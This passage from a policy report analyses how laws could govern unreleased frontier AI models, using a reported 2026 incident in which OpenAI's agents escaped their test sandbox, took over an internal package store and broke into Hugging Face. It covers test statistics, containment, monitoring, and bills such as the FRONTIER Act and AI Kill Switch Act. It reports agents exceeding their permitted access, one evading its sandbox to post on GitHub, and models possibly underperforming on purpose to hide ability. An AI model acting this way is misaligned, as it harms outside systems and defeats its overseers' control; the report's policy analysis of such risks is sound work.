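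| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes, unless the rule looks only at the firm running the test | Yes | No |
| Cyber ability at OpenAI's High level | Unknown before testing | Yes, if earlier tests showed it | Unknown, and any result soon dates | Possible, but perhaps nobody has checked |
| Public safeguards missing, with tools or network access | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has tools | Yes, once it has tools |
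| Large-scale internal use | Not by staff numbers, perhaps by agent-hours | Perhaps, through its other uses | Usually not | No |
| Earlier incident | Only if related models count | Only if it has caused one | Only if related models count | Only if the original model's record counts |

Only the developer-size and set-up criteria clearly cover the prototype before its test begins, and only the set-up criterion is likely to cover the university. Whether the university should have extra duties depends on the model. A research group that strips the safeguards from a downloadable model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 and connects it to the internet could harm outsiders much as a company could, but a group studying a small model on an isolated machine could not.

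### What ten attempts can show

Any trigger that includes an ability threshold depends on test results, which are less precise than they look. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The newer snapshot succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. The two ranges overlap, so this test alone can't establish that the model had improved. Even ten failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%.

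Suppose a law imposed extra controls on any model that succeeded in at least half of its intrusion attempts. In a test of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score below five about one time in six. If its developer ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score, the model's chance of escaping the controls would rise to 42%. The law should therefore require developers to declare their tests in advance and report every run.

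More runs would make the estimate more precise, and they cost little by the standards of frontier AI. About 320 runs would estimate a success rate near 30% to within five percentage points. The two Astra models cost $168 to $429 a run on AISI's harder range, so 320 runs would cost between $54,000 and $137,000. But extra runs cannot correct for an unrealistic test or poor tools. OpenAI's framework sensibly treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

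A low success rate also offers limited reassurance, because a developer can run many agents at once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 7% of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

### Change between assessments

If ability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly reports and eightfold in a year. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was slightly longer, at 4.7 months. At the four-month rate, a model that managed five-hour tasks in January, on AISI's measure of task length, would manage tasks of more than eight hours by April. If extra controls began at eight hours, the model could cross that threshold before its developer had to report again. Lawmakers could allow for this growth by setting the trigger at a little under five hours in this example.

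Anthropic tried something similar in an early policy, which called for tests every three months with enough safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If ability doubles every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold between tests.

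The alternative is to test after every important change, but then someone must decide which changes are important. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February and connects to new tools. By March it may be substantially different, although no single change was large enough to report. Eleven successive improvements of 5% compound to the same 1.7-fold growth. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the previous version.

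The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by naming events that can require an updated report, such as access to additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether a model received a new tool than whether it became materially more dangerous. Quick automatic tests on each major model snapshot could cover the periods between full assessments.

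### When the test is the dangerous act

A threshold based on hacking ability is circular. The developer has to run hacking tests to learn whether the model needs stronger containment, but if it does, the tests should have been run in that containment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

A test can create danger even when the model stays inside it, because the model may find new ways to attack widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, to see whether it could exploit them. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was reporting both to V8's maintainers.

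Developers could classify a new model provisionally, based on what earlier models could do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that after OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on one hacking exercise in about three months, the company began planning as though every new model might reach the High level. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, keeping it under stricter controls for 25 days before confirming its Critical rating.

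Provisional classification delays work when the guess about a model's capability is too high. OpenAI paused many jobs involving Astra, and its largest reinforcement learning run did not restart until 28 August. The guess can also be too low if a model improves unexpectedly. Even a correct guess achieves little if the duties attached to the classification are weak. OpenAI could easily have predicted that its prototype would be as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the High rating did not clearly require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a model with so few users.

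Developers could also test in stages, starting with the least dangerous tests. Ordinary programming problems make a good first stage because hacking skill tends to rise with programming skill and the model needs no attack tools. If a model programs as well as one known to be dangerous, developers could put it under strict containment before its first hacking test. Programming tests would underestimate models specially trained in hacking, so those should start under strict containment whatever their scores. A model might also do badly on purpose to hide its ability. OpenAI's framework handles this by redesigning the test or assuming a cautious upper limit.

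Staged testing still depends on the containment at each stage, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested. The most direct answer is to attach containment duties to the test itself. A developer would have to isolate and monitor any reasonably capable model before giving it attack tasks without its public safeguards, regardless of the result. The developer wouldn't need to know the model's exact ability first, but a provisional rating would help to decide how strong the isolation had to be and would spare researchers who work with weak models from these duties.

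This seems the best of the three answers, and the other two work well as additions to it. But a rule limited to hacking tests would be too narrow, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, in May. The basic duty to monitor should cover any training or evaluation in which a capable model uses tools, as OpenAI's rule now does. Isolation should be strictest for hacking tasks and for models already known to be good at them.

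## Which controls have been proposed, and which would reach internal models?

Proposed controls on AI developers range from a confidential notice to an order to switch a model off. A confidential notice might have alerted officials to trouble at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would not have stopped the agents. Rules on how companies contain and monitor their tests would have had a better chance of preventing the breach, but the most detailed bill in Congress leaves those rules mostly unwritten.

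That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and nearly the same definition of "deploy", so it too would require a public transparency report only at release. But several of its other duties expressly cover internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and receive the reports.

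### Notices and risk reports

The lightest control would be a short confidential notice to the government whenever a developer trains a new frontier model or starts running a markedly different version. Each notice would take a few hours of staff time. The main danger is that someone might obtain these notices and learn which companies have models worth stealing.

A notice requirement would not have prevented the July breach, because it does not make developers take precautions. It might have shortened the search for the source. An official with a list of unreleased models could have started calling their developers as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, five days before OpenAI announced its models' involvement.

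The FRONTIER Act would require less. Large developers would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but the registration, like New York's, identifies the company and not its models. Developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule, and officials would learn more from these summaries than from the registration.

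Companies would also have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether to use a model internally. The state laws require this only when the use is "extensive", a term they don't define, and the bill drops that condition. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the state laws largely let companies choose what to promise.

To be useful in a case like July's, a summary of risks would have to list the models and configurations that staff were running, which of them lacked public safeguards, what systems each could reach, how many agent-hours each had run, and any events staff had not yet explained. As *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends, it should also cover released models that staff run with fewer filters or wider access, which would include GPT-5.6 Sol.

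Even a good report would probably have missed the warning signs. A report for the second quarter of 2026 would have been due around the start of July, when OpenAI's incident responders still did not know how much the activity in May mattered. But preparing it might have led somebody to ask every team what it had seen, which could have been more useful than the report. The burden would be modest for companies of this size, though frequent reports could take safety staff away from watching the models.

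The bill's reporting requirements could also miss a company that keeps all its models internal. A "large" developer under the bill must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months and had revenue above $50 million. A well-funded company with only internal models might have almost no revenue, and would then escape the framework, the quarterly summaries, the yearly audit and the registration, however much it spent. The Under Secretary could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

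### Reporting near misses

The state laws cover few near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The FRONTIER Act keeps those laws' four categories of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement from two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

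Under that wording, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The earlier warnings might have been reportable too. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if the term covers the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package store, the report would have been due around 7 July, four days before the main attack on Hugging Face began.

Four days may not have been enough. The new office would have needed someone able to understand the report and call OpenAI, and it could not have stopped the tests without an emergency order. Still, 7 July was also the day OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, and managers who had just told the government that they had lost control of their agents might have thought harder about restarting them.

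A duty to report only known incidents does little when the developer hasn't looked for them, as with the April break-in that Anthropic discovered only in July. A reporting rule would work better if it also required developers to search the logs of their riskiest tests.

The paperwork would be a small burden, but too many trivial reports could make the important ones hard to find. The OpenAI model that got around its sandbox to post results on GitHub had arguably escaped its developer's control, though nobody appears to have been hurt. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 25* that OpenAI disclosed that case voluntarily. A company might disclose less if each disclosure could bring a penalty. The regulator could reduce this problem by accepting very short reports of harmless escapes and penalizing only concealment.

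Some likely victims want such reports. In Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Ian Reynolds, who manages AI policy at Hugging Face, called for better standardised disclosure.

### Containment and security standards

Unlike notices and reports, containment standards change how researchers work. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said at the same event in August that the bill assumes companies will do a lot on containment. After the OpenAI breach, he hoped to add explicit guidelines and wanted advice on how to write them.

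As introduced, the bill requires developers to protect unreleased weights from outsiders, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep a model out of outsiders' systems. The Under Secretary might be able to add that requirement, because the regulations on frameworks must cover the listed topics "at a minimum". But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer could challenge a containment rule on the grounds that the statute doesn't mention containment. Subramanyam's wording would remove the doubt about whether the Under Secretary can issue such a rule.

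*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving federal agencies six months to publish official hazard levels for cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, along with the safeguards each level requires. The proposal is based on American nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Common levels would stop each company from deciding for itself which models are dangerous, though officials would have to revise the cyber levels often.

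A standard that only banned direct internet access would have changed nothing in July, because OpenAI's sandbox already had none. Requiring live monitoring of the agents' reasoning, which these evaluations lacked, would have mattered more. So would requiring the company to stop a run whenever its agents start scanning the company's network, and to keep it stopped until someone has established why. A stopping rule would probably have ended the ExploitGym run on 27 June, when an alert about such scanning came in.

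These rules would cost more than reporting requirements, because monitoring takes computing power and each false alarm could pause an expensive run. But they would restrict how researchers run experiments, not what they study.

The standards would also have to cover contractors. The FRONTIER Act puts its duties on developers, so a testing firm like Irregular would have none unless it had trained a frontier model itself. But the bill requires auditors to look at how contractors carry out a developer's framework. That would give Anthropic or Meta a reason to check a tester's network settings, although it is a weaker safeguard than making the tester responsible.

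### Independent assessment

The FRONTIER Act would require two outside checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, and Illinois will also require such audits. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks and practices were good enough. The bill expressly extends this second check to internal use.

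The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. It would also have to file an extra report within seven days if new abilities or changes to a model made an earlier favourable finding wrong, a duty well suited to fast-changing internal models.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This will be hard to apply to a research prototype, because much of the benefit of testing one is knowledge, and the tests are partly meant to find out how large the risk is.

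A report every six months could easily have missed the few weeks between the first warnings and the breach. OpenAI ran its evaluations without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and a competent verifier had a better chance of noticing that ongoing weakness. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own checks.

Other proposals would put assessors closer to the developers' work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government itself to test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. Private verifiers could add to this later, but under ARI's plan only the government could impose binding consequences. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place independent examiners inside the companies, and compares them to the Pentagon staff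 who work in weapons contractors' factories. An examiner at OpenAI on 27 June might at least have questioned the decision to let the run continue.

The obstacle is a shortage of methods and people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June because its evaluations and audits depend on methodologies "that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to expect a shortage of verifiers. Companies already above the spending threshold would have a year to hire one after the government licensed the first verifier with spare capacity, and the Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether there were enough of them.

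Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity may attract firms to the business, but it removes one of their reasons to be careful.

### Permission before internal use

A stricter rule would require official approval before a company could use a model internally. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave that decision to the company, subject to the minimum requirements for its framework and to later review.

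A coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, has asked for controls that come closer to requiring approval. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by ARI (2026), the groups called for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally". They also want mandatory independent audits, though the letter does not propose a licence for each model.

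The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would not control internal use in this way, because its 2025 text treats a system as deployed when it leaves the developer's custody.

Requiring permission for internal deployment would have come too late for OpenAI's prototype, which was still being tested, so the requirement would have had to cover the test itself. An official might well have approved the test in June, because OpenAI had checked the sandbox and did not know about the flaws its agents would exploit. An official seems more likely to have refused to let the tests resume on 7 July. A narrower rule could require permission only to restart tests after agents had broken out of their assigned environment, which would not affect most research.

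Requiring permission for every model would cause long delays. European authorities may take 90 days to decide on work with the riskiest microbes in new premises. If officials took that long over a model, the length of cyber task that the best models can manage would grow by more than half in the meantime, at the rate AISI estimated in February. Officials could avoid much of this delay by approving test facilities instead, but they would know less about each model.

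### Emergency suspension

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, issued without notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Violations could carry penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

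This power clearly covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to retrained versions of the named model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Related versions can be missed, as in July, when OpenAI at first overlooked one from its prototype's family.

An order would probably not have come in time to prevent the breach. The bill keeps the state laws' high threshold for catastrophic risk, and before 11 July the known harm was mostly to OpenAI's own systems. By the time OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible, it had already begun shutting down the runs.

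Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a different emergency power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it. Covered incidents include concealment from a monitoring system and loss of control, and neither has to cause a minimum amount of damage to count.

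However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the Hugging Face breach might not qualify, as TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) notes. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, before the breach became public, though the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill ten days later.

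The bill's exclusion for testing has limits. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. That argument might fail, because the bill doesn't require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment. The agents that first misused OpenAI's network in May were in training, which is harder to call a test. If OpenAI had recognised that activity as a loss of control in late May, the bill's 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, about two weeks before the alert of 27 June.

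It is also unclear whether the bill covers internal models. The bill applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to third parties and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If the phrase means expensive AI systems in general, OpenAI's prototype would be covered because OpenAI sells other systems. If it means only the particular system, a model that stays internal would not be covered. Congress could fix both problems by changing a few words in the bill.

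Suspension is the most disruptive of these controls because it can stop harmless work along with the dangerous experiment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on a provisional order, but courts could review only constitutional challenges until there was a final order. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no set expiry date. Supporters argue that companies benefit from being able to stop their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go faster.

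Critics of emergency powers should also consider what the government already does. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Lawfare reports that law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued that export controls already work as a kill switch with serious due-process problems. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would be an improvement, but officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction.

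Each of these powers also depends on someone recognising an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the recent proposals for leaving the triggers undefined and the shutdown controls untested. In June, OpenAI's own staff misjudged the warnings even though they had far more information than a government department would have had.

### How the bills compare

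In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to models breaking out of test environments but does not specify which duties would apply before release. Maloy wants companies to show their work before systems "go into wide use", which could mean duties starting at release or somewhat earlier.

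| Bill | Trigger | Reach over internal models | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Clear: risk summaries, incident reports, outside assessment and emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day for most duties; $10 million and possible prison for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July; not enacted |
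| AI Kill Switch Act | System built with over $100 million of computing; company earns $500 million a year from such technology | Disputable, and incidents during structured tests are excluded | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | Introduced in July; not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI; details to come | Not specified in the announcement | Civil penalties and emergency powers | Outline published; bill text to come |
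| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Advanced AI systems | Weak: enforcement begins when a system leaves the developer's custody | Applies only after external release | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Subramanyam had hoped the committee would work on the text in September. Other bills include the American AI Security Act, which Mills (2026) dates to 18 September in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models.

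The bills also differ over state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. For internal models, replacing state duties with federal ones looks beneficial in principle, because the federal reporting duty is broader and the assessments are more thorough. But *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill has no severability language. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state duties could survive, leaving less oversight than there is now.

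The FRONTIER Act also lacks protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal a problem with a secret model. California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers, and those protections might survive because the bill does not list whistleblowing among the subjects it bars states from regulating. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further.

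In November, California published recommendations for state-set baseline safety standards, which may reach internal models. Bureau of AI reports that the recommendations include emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act could block at least some of the plan.

### Voluntary steps and the British proposal

Companies have tightened their own controls while Congress negotiates. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, and Redwood Research to check its findings about the breach, and promised a slower rollout of its next model (Coleman, 2026). These steps addressed real weaknesses, but OpenAI chose the reviewers.

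Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not by itself stop the company's staff from running the model. Anthropic's six-week delay to its latest frontier model, announced in November, was costly for a company in a close race and is good evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. The equivalent step for an internal model would be to pause training or tests until containment was ready, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra.

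A company can also end voluntary steps whenever it wants. A competitor's release could make a six-week delay much harder to extend, and no outsider could require the company to extend it.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of common principles for governments to agree on. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published on 30 November 2026.

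The compact could reach internal models if its wording does not tie the commitments to products, since human oversight and incident disclosure matter as much inside a laboratory as after release. Including China would also weaken the objection that safety rules only slow down the countries that adopt them. But inspectors would find it much harder to verify promises about secret models than about public ones, and a compact of principles would probably need national laws to give anyone the right to inspect those models.
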